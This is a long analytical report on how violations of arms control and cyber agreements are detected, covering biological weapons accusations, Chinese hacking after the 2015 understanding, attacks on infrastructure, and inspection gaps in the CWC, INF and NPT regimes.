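The U.S. State Department concludes in its arms control compliance report that the Soviet biological weapons programme never ended and that Russia absorbed it. The department used to be much less sure. Its 2010 report found no evidence that Russia's dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications, broke the convention, according to the Arms Control Association. By 2021 the department had found Russia in violation, according to a passage quoted in legislation in the U.S. Congress. The public evidence in the 2025 report is mostly circumstantial: incomplete declarations, closed military sites and costly renovations at an institute in Sergiyev Posad that once developed viruses as weapons.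 A defensive programme might also need a renovated laboratory. The department may have better evidence in its classified annexes, but outsiders cannot assess it.

Russia rejects the accusations. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman called the 2021 report "information noise", according to Arms Control Today. Russia also makes its own accusations, including one in 2020 about an American-funded laboratory in Georgia, which the Pentagon denied.

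American officials believe that North Korea had biological weapons capabilities by the 1960s. They also say it can genetically engineer organisms and could probably spread germs with sprayers or poison pens. South Korea's defence ministry wrote in 2022 that the North was believed able to produce anthrax and smallpox on its own, though that ability would not prove that it has a weapons programme. North Korea said in 2017 that it opposes developing or possessing biological weapons. No inspector has ever tested either side's account, so the American assessment rests on intelligence that the public cannot see.

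Iran joined the convention in 1973 and has publicly renounced biological weapons. It has appeared in every American compliance report since 1993. The State Department suspects that Iran keeps legitimate research ready for a quick switch to weapons production, but says it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered this.

American officials assess that China ran an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the convention in 1984, so if that is right, it violated the treaty for several years. The State Department's formal finding is weaker, expressing only concern about China's compliance. The Chinese government says that it has always complied and never had an active biological weapons programme.

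### How the 2005 list held up

The American list was longer twenty years earlier. In its August 2005 report, the State Department accused six states of breaking the BWC, more than it accused of breaking any other treaty. A senior official told reporters at the time that verifying compliance with the BWC was a "real challenge", according to Arms Control Today.

In 2003 the US State Department accused Cuba of having "at least a limited developmental offensive" biological weapons effort. By 2010 it wrote that the available information did not point to activity banned by the convention, and it later stopped raising the subject.

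Syria's entry was partly confirmed. A Syrian spokesman said in 2012 that the country had biological warfare materials, and in 2014 Syria declared stocks of the plant toxin ricin and facilities for making it. The counts below exclude Syria because it is not a party to the convention.

Russia, North Korea, Iran and China are still on the US State Department's list, but the same government made both the original assessments in 2005 and the later ones. Since then, no confession, defector or inspection has publicly confirmed any of the four entries, and the department has softened two of them to concerns.

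Outsiders accused Libya of having a biological weapons programme between 1982 and 2003, and in December 2003 its government promised to eliminate one. Inspectors then found no evidence that it had existed. Together with the mistaken claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion, this makes five accusations with some kind of outcome. Later evidence confirmed the accusation against the Soviet Union and partly confirmed the one against Syria, but did not support those against Libya and Iraq. The United States dropped its accusation against Cuba. These five are not a random sample, because accusations usually get tested only after a government falls or opens up, but they suggest that an American accusation about biological weapons, taken alone, is far from proof.

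### Low, middle and high counts

The number of violators depends on how much evidence a forecaster demands. The low count includes only parties whose violations are supported by confessions, documents or inspectors. The middle count adds parties that the State Department believes had an offensive programme while they were bound by the convention. The high count adds the department's weaker concerns and the old accusations against Cuba and Libya.

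| Count | Violators at any time since 1975 | Rate per party | Violators in 2024 | Rate per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Soviet Union, South Africa, Iraq | 1.6% (3 of 189) | None | 0% |
| Middle | The same three, North Korea, China | 2.6% (5 of 189) | Russia, North Korea | 1.1% (2 of 189) |
| High | The same five, Iran, Cuba, Libya | 4.2% (8 of 189) | Russia, North Korea, Iran, China | 2.1% (4 of 189) |

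Russia and the Soviet Union count as one party. Excluding Iraq because it made its weapons before ratifying would lower the low-count rate to 1.1%. Using the State Department's total of 186 parties would change each rate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The middle count is the best starting point for most forecasts, because the low count includes only programmes that governments have admitted and the high count includes accusations that the accuser has since dropped. None of the three corrects for undiscovered programmes, and there could be several, given a yearly detection probability near 7%.

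The low count gives about 34 party-years of breach out of roughly 6,700, or 0.5%. The Soviet Union accounts for 17 of these, South Africa for 12 and Iraq for 5. The middle count gives about 110 party-years, or 1.6%, mostly from Russia and North Korea.

All five violators in the middle count were already in breach by 1991. Nobody has established that any party began a new violation after that, and the State Department has not formally found one. The end of the Cold War may have removed some motives, and the convention may have made biological weapons less respectable. There may also be later violations that outsiders have not yet found. If the chance of detection is 7% a year, a programme that began in 2016 would still have about an even chance of being secret today.

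### Verification talks in late 2026

The parties agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again, in a working group that also covers six other topics. The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on a report that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt it.

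If adopted, the draft would create another working group to develop compliance and verification measures, possibly including legally binding ones, but it would not bring in inspectors. By late August, delegates had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events, including almost all the paragraphs on what the verification discussions might cover. These acceptances hold only if delegates agree on the entire report, which any delegation can block.

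The phrase "legally binding" was among the hardest to agree on, and the United States questioned it in August. India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all parties. Iran and Russia had objected to the draft at recent sessions, and Russia had already blocked the adoption of an agenda at the parties' annual meeting in December 2025. The parties also had a long-running dispute over whether exporting countries may refuse to sell biological materials and equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) questioned whether the progress in August was enough to finish on time.

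The American position is unclear because the United States has also called for verification. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The government published no plan. According to The Trench, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed possible uses of AI at an event in Geneva that December, including helping states complete their declarations, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He also said that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but his closing remarks on verification did not mention AI. In March 2026 he told senators in his testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*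 (DiNanno, 2026), that he wanted the system "in the very near term".

Experts disagree about how much the missing details matter. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to stop analysing the proposal and use the political opening. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues more cautiously that AI cannot create a verification regime the parties have not agreed to, but could build trust by improving how they collect and compare information.

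China's declarations omit research on marine toxins at Chinese institutions. Software that compared declarations with scientific papers could flag such an omission if the research had been published. It would have been much less likely to find Biopreparat's weapons work, which the Soviet Union neither declared nor published.

If the December session fails, the parties may not try again soon. The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that the process it started "risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to ask privately whether a different forum might work better, and CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol. The protocol would suit investigations of alleged attacks, but it bans only use, so it would not help uncover a secret stockpile.

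## Cyber norms: violations detected without inspectors

The Soviet Union and South Africa could hide biological weapons for more than a decade because the work took place on their own territory. Hackers have to enter someone else's computers, so their victims can sometimes catch them without any right to inspect. In 2015 governments made two commitments about hacking. Neither provides for inspection, but outsiders have found evidence of many violations.

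### The two commitments

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding on commercial spying. According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The understanding did not cover other spying, so a Chinese agency could still steal a fighter jet's design for the air force, but not a solar panel's design for a Chinese manufacturer.

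Ministers agreed to set up a hotline and to meet twice a year to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. Neither side gained any way to check for theft. The AI incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 also has no verification, as Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

The other commitment came from the United Nations, where in mid-2015 experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, recommended 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under one norm in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), states should not conduct or knowingly support hacking that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or stops it serving the public, if doing so would break their obligations under international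 law.

The General Assembly called on all members to follow the report. Kastelic's *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026) found no state that explicitly opposed the norms in UN talks between 2021 and 2025. States can report on their own compliance, and Russia submitted a paper on how its laws match the norms. A permanent UN forum held its first substantive session in July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Governments still disagree over whether to focus on the existing norms or negotiate new, binding ones.

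### How an intrusion becomes an accusation

Most discoveries begin when a security company or one of the victim's employees notices an unfamiliar login or program. Investigators copy the intruder's tools and trace the servers that controlled them. They then compare the tools and servers with those from earlier break-ins and group the break-ins that seem to be the work of the same hackers.

Attribution means working out who the hackers are. The American security company FireEye described its method in *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study of 72 groups that it suspected were Chinese. Its analysts look at language settings in the malicious software, the hours when the hackers work, the location of their servers and the kind of data they want. No single clue is decisive, so the analysts build a case over time.

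Tying a group to a government is even harder. FireEye believed that its 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and it doubted that the Chinese government directed them all to the same degree. Fortune (2025) reported that American officials believe China pays private hackers partly so that it can deny involvement.

Hackers can also plant false clues. In February 2018 someone disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software built to look North Korean, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Analysts can look for more clues before naming a group, but *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of how distinctive hacking groups are, points out that the more behaviours analysts need to see, the more attacks they will fail to attribute.

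The 2015 UN report says that states should substantiate accusations, and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. Grigsby (2015) writes in *The 2015 GGE Report* that Russia asked for that text at the last minute. No international body rules on whether the evidence is good enough. The accuser usually keeps its best intelligence secret, and the accused denies the accusation.

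Many intrusions never lead to an accusation. A blackout is obvious, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never know. Companies that discover an intrusion often don't disclose it. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 3% of cyber incidents become public, with a bias by industry, company revenue and type of incident.

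Even so, a government that hacks often will probably get caught at least once. Suppose victims notice half of its intrusions, disclose a fifth of those, and investigators trace half of the disclosed ones to the government. Outsiders would learn of only 5% of its intrusions. But if it carried out 50 independent intrusions, the chance that they would learn of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Outsiders have far fewer separate chances to detect a secret weapons laboratory.

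### Chinese intrusions before and after the understanding

FireEye's study, the main source of numbers, found 262 successful break-ins by the 72 groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 at American organisations and 80 in 25 other countries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the number of active intrusions fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives a peak of more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016.

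The monthly figures almost certainly count every intrusion still under way, since 60 new break-ins a month would have passed 262 within five months. A fall could therefore mean fewer break-ins or shorter ones. Victims were noticing intrusions sooner, and in the cases FireEye investigated, the median time to discovery fell from 229 days in 2013 to 146 days in 2015. With a delay of almost five months, many intrusions from spring 2016 were probably still undiscovered when FireEye published in June. Both effects exaggerate the decline, but they are unlikely to account for a drop of 90%.

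FireEye counted break-ins, whereas the two presidents' understanding bans theft for commercial advantage. The company described ten sets of intrusions at American, European and Asian firms from around the time of the understanding to mid-2016. Hackers stole passwords in several and packed up files in two, apparently to send out, but FireEye did not report seeing trade secrets leave any of the networks after September 2015. Some targets, such as navigation technology, had both military and commercial uses, so even a confirmed theft would not have proved a violation.

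### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began too early for the understanding to have caused all of it. FireEye dates it to mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement and just after the United States had indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions against hackers. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit that September, possibly because China wanted to avoid embarrassing him. The threat of punishment may have led China to make the promise, and may also explain much of the decline.

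China was also reorganising its military. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote the American part of a review summarised in ASPI's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018), describes army hackers who used official equipment after hours to steal for private profit. Xi's anti-corruption campaign, under way by 2013, cracked down on them. In December 2015 the army moved its hackers into a new Strategic Support Force and had them focus on military goals. The new force could explain why intrusions stayed low, but not why they started to fall, because the decline began some 18 months earlier.

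Other experts thought Chinese hackers had become harder to detect. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute told MIT Technology Review that China had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more precise theft. According to ASPI, commercial spying passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilful. If the true number of intrusions halved and the probability of detecting each one dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, the recorded number would fall by 90%.

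FireEye saw no coordinated change of tactics by mid-2016. One group replaced its tools after a report exposed them in 2014, while another used the same tools for two years. This is only weak evidence against a general order to hide better, because the groups that hid best would be missing from FireEye's data.

There are some signs of real compliance. One group apparently stopped attacking organisations in the United States but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan. *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), a report by the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, said that Chinese activity continued "at lower volumes" than before September 2015. Most of the operations detected against private industry targeted defence contractors or technology companies that also served governments. The Diplomat (2018) inferred from this that the understanding may have worked as intended.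 *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement* (Chua, 2017), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, concluded that the agreement had sped up an existing decline and that China had made a genuine effort to comply.

But FireEye found the decline across all 26 countries in its data, and none of them had such a promise from China when the decline began. Most likely, American pressure and Xi's reforms reduced the number of intrusions, and the understanding reinforced this for a year or two. Better concealment probably makes the decline look larger than it was.

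### Later charges against China

By 2018 few Western specialists thought China was keeping its promise. The ASPI review judged China clearly or probably in breach of its commitments to the United States, Germany and Australia. The German evidence was thin, since it included a survey figure that covered cyber espionage from every source, not just China. Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, argued that the number of attacks was the wrong measure, because a few well-chosen thefts could do more economic harm than many careless ones.

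American prosecutors have supplied the most specific accusations:

- In November 2017 they charged three Chinese nationals with hacking three companies between 2011 and May 2017, but did not allege that the government had directed them.
- In December 2018 they charged two men with a long campaign against technology companies on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. American officials said that this broke the 2015 commitment.
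- In 2021 they charged four more people, three of them state security officers from Hainan province, over the theft of business secrets and research on infectious diseases, according to the US Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*.

Other cases are less clearly violations of the promise. The 12 people charged in March 2025 allegedly targeted dissidents, news organisations, government agencies and universities, which is mostly political spying. Italy has extradited Xu Zewei, whom the US Department of Justice accuses of stealing COVID-19 research in 2020 under the direction of Shanghai's state security bureau. The alleged theft would have violated the promise if the research was meant for Chinese companies, but not if it was meant for public health officials.

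Indictments are only accusations, and most of the defendants live in China and will never stand trial. In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer, of plotting to steal aviation secrets, but he relied more on recruiting insiders than on hacking. China denies stealing trade secrets and accuses the United States of doing so. In December 2024 China's computer emergency centre blamed American intelligence for thefts from two Chinese technology organisations.

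### Attacks on infrastructure

The General Assembly endorsed the UN norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Governments have since blamed one another for many similar attacks.

| Date | Target and effect | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Three Ukrainian power distributors; blackouts lasting hours | Ukraine blamed Russia within days; the US charged Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 |
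| May 2017 | Computers worldwide; British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments | The US and Britain blamed North Korea in December 2017 |
| June 2017 | Ukrainian banks, ministries and power companies, then firms worldwide | The US and Britain blamed Russia's military in February 2018 |
| February 2022 | A satellite network that Ukraine's army used; tens of thousands of modems failed across Europe | The EU, Britain and the US blamed Russia in May 2022 |
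| November 2023 | Control devices at American water utilities | The US blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards within weeks |
| April 2025 | A Norwegian dam; a valve stayed open for four hours | Norway blamed pro-Russian hackers in August 2025 |
| December 2025 | More than 30 Polish wind and solar sites and a heating plant; no blackout | Analysts blamed Russian intelligence in January 2026 |
| January 2026 | Power in Caracas during the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro | American officials told reporters that US hackers had cut it |

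Governments or analysts named a culprit within eight months in every case, compared with about 14 years for the Soviet and South African biological weapons programmes. They did not always name the same one. In the Polish case, the national response team found links to a group associated with Russia's domestic security service, while the security company ESET suspected a group from military intelligence. Both attributions were to Russia, which is enough for counting violations by state. The Norwegian case is harder to attribute to a state, because hackers who support Russia may not work for it.

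### Why the violation rate is uncertain

The infrastructure norm does not define "critical infrastructure". A later expert group confirmed in 2021 that each state decides which infrastructure is critical, according to the United Nations. Grigsby counted 16 critical sectors in the United States and nine in Germany. The American list includes film studios, so North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures would probably have fallen under the norm had it existed then.

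The norm also covers only deliberate damage or disruption that breaks international law. North Korea may not have meant to hit hospitals with its software, which spread indiscriminately. The Caracas blackout counts as a violation only if the American operation was unlawful, which governments dispute. Russian hackers got into the operational networks of American energy companies in 2017, according to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Gaining access without causing damage probably does not violate the norm, even if the purpose was to prepare for sabotage.

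If only Russia is counted as a violator, 0.5% of the UN's 193 members have violated the norms since 2015. Adding North Korea, Iran and the United States raises the rate to 2.1%. For the US-China understanding, the rate is 50% of the parties if only the American accusations are right and 100% if the Chinese ones are too. The ambiguities in that understanding create what CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) calls a "grey zone" around non-compliance. The State Department's yearly compliance report covers arms control, so it does not settle either count.

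A forecaster can avoid some of this by predicting an event that is easier to define, such as at least one foreign government publicly blaming a given state for a cyberattack that interrupted electricity, water or hospital care. This measure would miss quiet intrusions and include some false accusations, but two people using the same news reports would count roughly the same number of events.

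## Violations that happened despite inspection

Unlike a cyberattack, a hidden weapons plant usually has no victims who might notice it, which is one reason some treaties provide for inspections. These include the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States violated all three anyway, mostly by doing the forbidden work in places that inspectors had no reason or no right to visit.

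### What chemical weapons inspectors check

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in April 1997. Each party must declare any chemical weapons it holds, the plants that made them, and civilian factories that handle chemicals useful for weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) count the weapons, watch the owner destroy them, and routinely visit some of the factories. The convention also bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, including common ones, such as chlorine, that inspectors do not track.

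Inspection of declared stockpiles worked well. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agent and finished destroying it in September 2017. The United States declared 27,770 tonnes and finished in July 2023, which completed the destruction of every stockpile declared by then. Both countries missed the convention's 2012 deadline, but they did so openly and under inspection, and the other parties gave them more time.

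A declaration can be wrong even when nobody is cheating. Albania joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1994 but did not acknowledge its 16 tonnes of mustard agent until 2003. Its post-communist governments had apparently lost track of the stock, which the communist regime had left in bunkers.

States often file their yearly industry declarations late. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) counted 72 states that met the March 2026 deadline, four fewer than the year before. For 2024, 25 states filed late. But lateness is a poor indicator of cheating. Russia filed on time in both years, while Luxembourg, which had nothing to declare, filed its 2024 form almost eight months late.

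### Syria's hidden chemical weapons

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed under American and Russian pressure to give up its chemical weapons to avert air strikes (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Syria joined the CWC and declared 1,308 tonnes of mustard agent and ingredients for other agents, along with 27 production facilities. Inspectors verified the destruction of everything it had declared.

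The OPCW doubted from the start that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was complete. It has raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014, and only seven had been settled by May 2026, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared.

Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. Victims, doctors and journalists reported the attacks within hours, and international investigators then worked out what had happened. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the government for several attacks between 2014 and 2017, including a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. After Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate, OPCW members voted in June 2018 to create their own team to identify perpetrators. In 2023 that team found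 reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had dropped chlorine on Douma in April 2018.

The OPCW's response was slow. In July 2020 its Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and settle the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

Inspectors found the hidden weapons only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Besides the 26 sites Syria had declared, the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have belonged to the programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of them and had found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels. The work was difficult even though the host government cooperated. Someone removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo, and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February forced the inspectors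 out of Syria in March.

They returned, and in May 2026 they and Syrian teams located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria later found another production facility and another chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Syrian authorities have detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme.

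The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026. The decision was by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. As of late May, Syria had completed none of the steps demanded in 2020, but OPCW members had agreed the previous November that the Council could take partial progress into account. In November 2026, the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect the declaration ever to be 100% accurate.

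The inspectors were right to distrust Assad's declaration, but proving this took 12 years and a change of government. Libya's case was similar. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the convention in 2004 and declared 24.7 tonnes of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities declared several hundred mustard-filled shells he had withheld.

### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter fell ill in Salisbury, England, from a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. In August 2020 another Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian state for both poisonings, but Russia denies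 responsibility.

OPCW laboratories confirmed the type of poison in both cases, but the OPCW did not say who had made it. British police and intelligence agencies traced the Salisbury attack to Russian military intelligence officers. More than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats in response, and the United States found Russia in violation of the CWC.

Routine inspection had little chance of preventing either attack. An assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent, which a small undeclared laboratory can make. The convention's list of chemicals that governments must account for did not include any Novichoks until June 2020, and even then it did not include the variant used on Navalny. Five months before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW announced the destruction of Russia's whole declared arsenal, which could be accurate even if a few undeclared grams remained elsewhere.

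### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

The CWC lets any party demand an inspection anywhere on another party's territory, including at undeclared sites, and the host may not refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host can cover sensitive equipment, but it must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. In 29 years, no party has demanded such an inspection.

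A government that suspects cheating may prefer not to request an inspection, because one that finds nothing can look like proof of innocence. Yet a violator can move a small stock of chemicals or clean a laboratory in four and a half days. As Ifft points out in *Witness for the Prosecution*, inspectors may also have visited the wrong site or come at the wrong time, so they can sometimes establish a violation but should hesitate to certify compliance.

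The accusing government would also have to name a place, which could expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. Ifft suggests that governments could point inspectors towards suspicious sites without saying how they learned of them, though he accepts that such tips would be less credible.

An accuser also risks retaliation, since the accused state can demand an inspection in return. It would be awkward for the United States to accuse another state because its own law allows the president to refuse a CWC inspection.

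Governments have also had less confrontational options than challenge inspections. Britain invited OPCW experts onto its own territory to analyse the Salisbury poison, and the Security Council and the OPCW set up special missions in Syria. Neither approach would help to find a secret factory in a powerful country that admits only routine inspectors. It is hard to say which of these reasons matters most, because governments rarely explain requests they did not make. But since no government uses challenge inspections, the CWC's real chance of detecting an undeclared site is probably much lower than its text suggests.

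### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

By the end of May 1991, the United States had destroyed about 800 missiles under the INF Treaty and the Soviet Union about 1,800, while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspections continued for another ten years. Each side could make a limited number of short-notice visits to listed sites, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories.

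Nobody has shown that either side built or kept a banned missile during the 13 years of inspections. The closest thing to a scandal came in 1990, when it emerged that the Soviet Union had passed missiles of a banned type to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without telling American negotiators. American officials called this bad faith.

Inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia soon grew openly unhappy with the treaty, according to the State Department's 2019 findings, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces. In October 2004 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave. In 2007 he raised the possibility that both countries withdraw, but the United States declined.

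By then Russia was probably already developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. It disguised the flight tests by exploiting an exception in the treaty. A party could test a cruise missile from land at more than 500 kilometres if the missile was meant for ships or submarines and flew from a fixed launcher. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Either set of tests could have passed as legal, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile able to fly a forbidden distance.

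The United States announced the violation in July 2014. It raised the matter with senior Russian officials more than 30 times from May 2013 onwards, and imposed export restrictions on two Russian organisations. The treaty's commission for settling disputes was little help because it did not meet between October 2003 and November 2016. According to the United States, Russia had deployed several battalions of the missile by the end of 2018.

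Russian officials said at first that they did not know which missile the Americans meant. After American officials publicly named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia confirmed that it existed but said its maximum range was 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed a launcher and a missile canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its canister.

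Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty with target missiles used in missile defence tests, with armed drones, and with a missile defence site in Romania whose launchers, Russia said, could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States rejected all three charges. The complaint about the launchers had some technical basis. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The Pentagon said, however, that the system in Romania was configured differently.

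The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, and its withdrawal took effect that August.

### Did inspection fail in the INF case?

The dates support the people who blame the end of inspections. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, observe that ten years of inspection after the missiles were gone seemed adequate in 1987 but turned out not to be. (They put the gap between the last inspection and the American announcement at 15 years, but it was 13.) They conclude that negotiators should not accept weaker verification just because relations have improved.

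It's not clear that continuing the inspections would have caught the 9M729 missile. Inspectors could visit only sites on an agreed list, so they could have missed a missile that Russia designed and built elsewhere. Russia's motive also changed after the inspectors left, when its officials began to complain that neighbouring countries were acquiring missiles of the same range. With that grievance, Russia might have cheated even with inspectors in the country, or it might have left the treaty openly.

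It is fairest to count the INF Treaty as an inspected treaty until May 2001, when inspections ended, and after that as one that relied on national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors). The 9M729 violation happened after inspections ended, so it counts against the treaties that relied on national technical means.

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the accounts, measure the material, and install seals and cameras. Until the 1990s, they mostly verified whether the declared material was still where it should be. They had much less chance of noticing material or equipment that a government had never declared.

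Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, in the 1980s and found the declared reactor fuel in place. But from about 1982 Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive searches. A defector described the enrichment equipment, and that June inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of it away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The IAEA's board declared Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement the following month.

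Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had started a crash program to make a bomb from the inspected reactor fuel, which the war interrupted. Inspectors would probably have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but by then Iraq might not have cared.

In Libya, inspectors visited a declared research reactor but did not know about uranium experiments that had started in the early 1980s. From the late 1990s Libya also bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted and searched, and in December Gaddafi gave up the programme. The inspectors contributed mainly afterwards, by working out what Libya had bought and made.

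Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001 without telling the IAEA. Israel discovered the reactor and bombed it in September 2007. Syria cleared away the ruins and called the building a non-nuclear military site. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach. The agency reported in 2025 that samples from a related site also contained uranium particles.

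The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA drew up in 1997, was the main response to the Iraqi failure. According to the U.S. State Department, it gives the agency wider access to information and locations, so that inspectors can look for undeclared work as well as check declared material. Governments must report on uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing and some research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places at a day's notice and take swabs that can pick up microscopic traces of uranium.

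The protocol has exposed at least one breach. In 2004, just after bringing it into force, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. But the protocol is voluntary, so the states that most need watching can decline it. Syria, for example, never accepted it.

The IAEA also has an older power to demand a special inspection of an undeclared site. It has used this power against an unwilling government only once, in 1993, and that government, North Korea, refused. It never formally demanded a special inspection in Syria. Like the CWC's challenge inspection, this power has had little practical effect.

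### How the violations escaped

| Route of escape | Cases | Who exposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared site | Iraqi, Libyan and Syrian nuclear work; chemical munitions hidden by Syria and Libya | Defectors, foreign intelligence, new governments |
| Activity outside the inspectors' coverage | Chlorine attacks in Syria; Novichok poisonings | Victims |
| Inspection lapsed | Russia's 9M729 missile | American intelligence |
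| Open defiance | Syria's attacks after investigators had blamed it; its refusal of the 2020 demands | Already known |

A case can fit more than one row. For instance, the Novichok probably came from an undeclared laboratory, and Assad's government kept carrying out attacks and always denied them.

Undeclared sites are the largest group, with five cases. Inspectors did not make the initial discovery in any of them, although they suspected for years that Syria was hiding chemical weapons. Firm evidence emerged about 6 years after the breach began for the Syrian reactor, 8 for Libya's chemical shells, 9 for Iraq, 13 for Syria's chemical munitions and 21 for Libya's nuclear work. The average is about 11 years, or about 8 if Libya's nuclear breach is counted only from its first centrifuge purchases.

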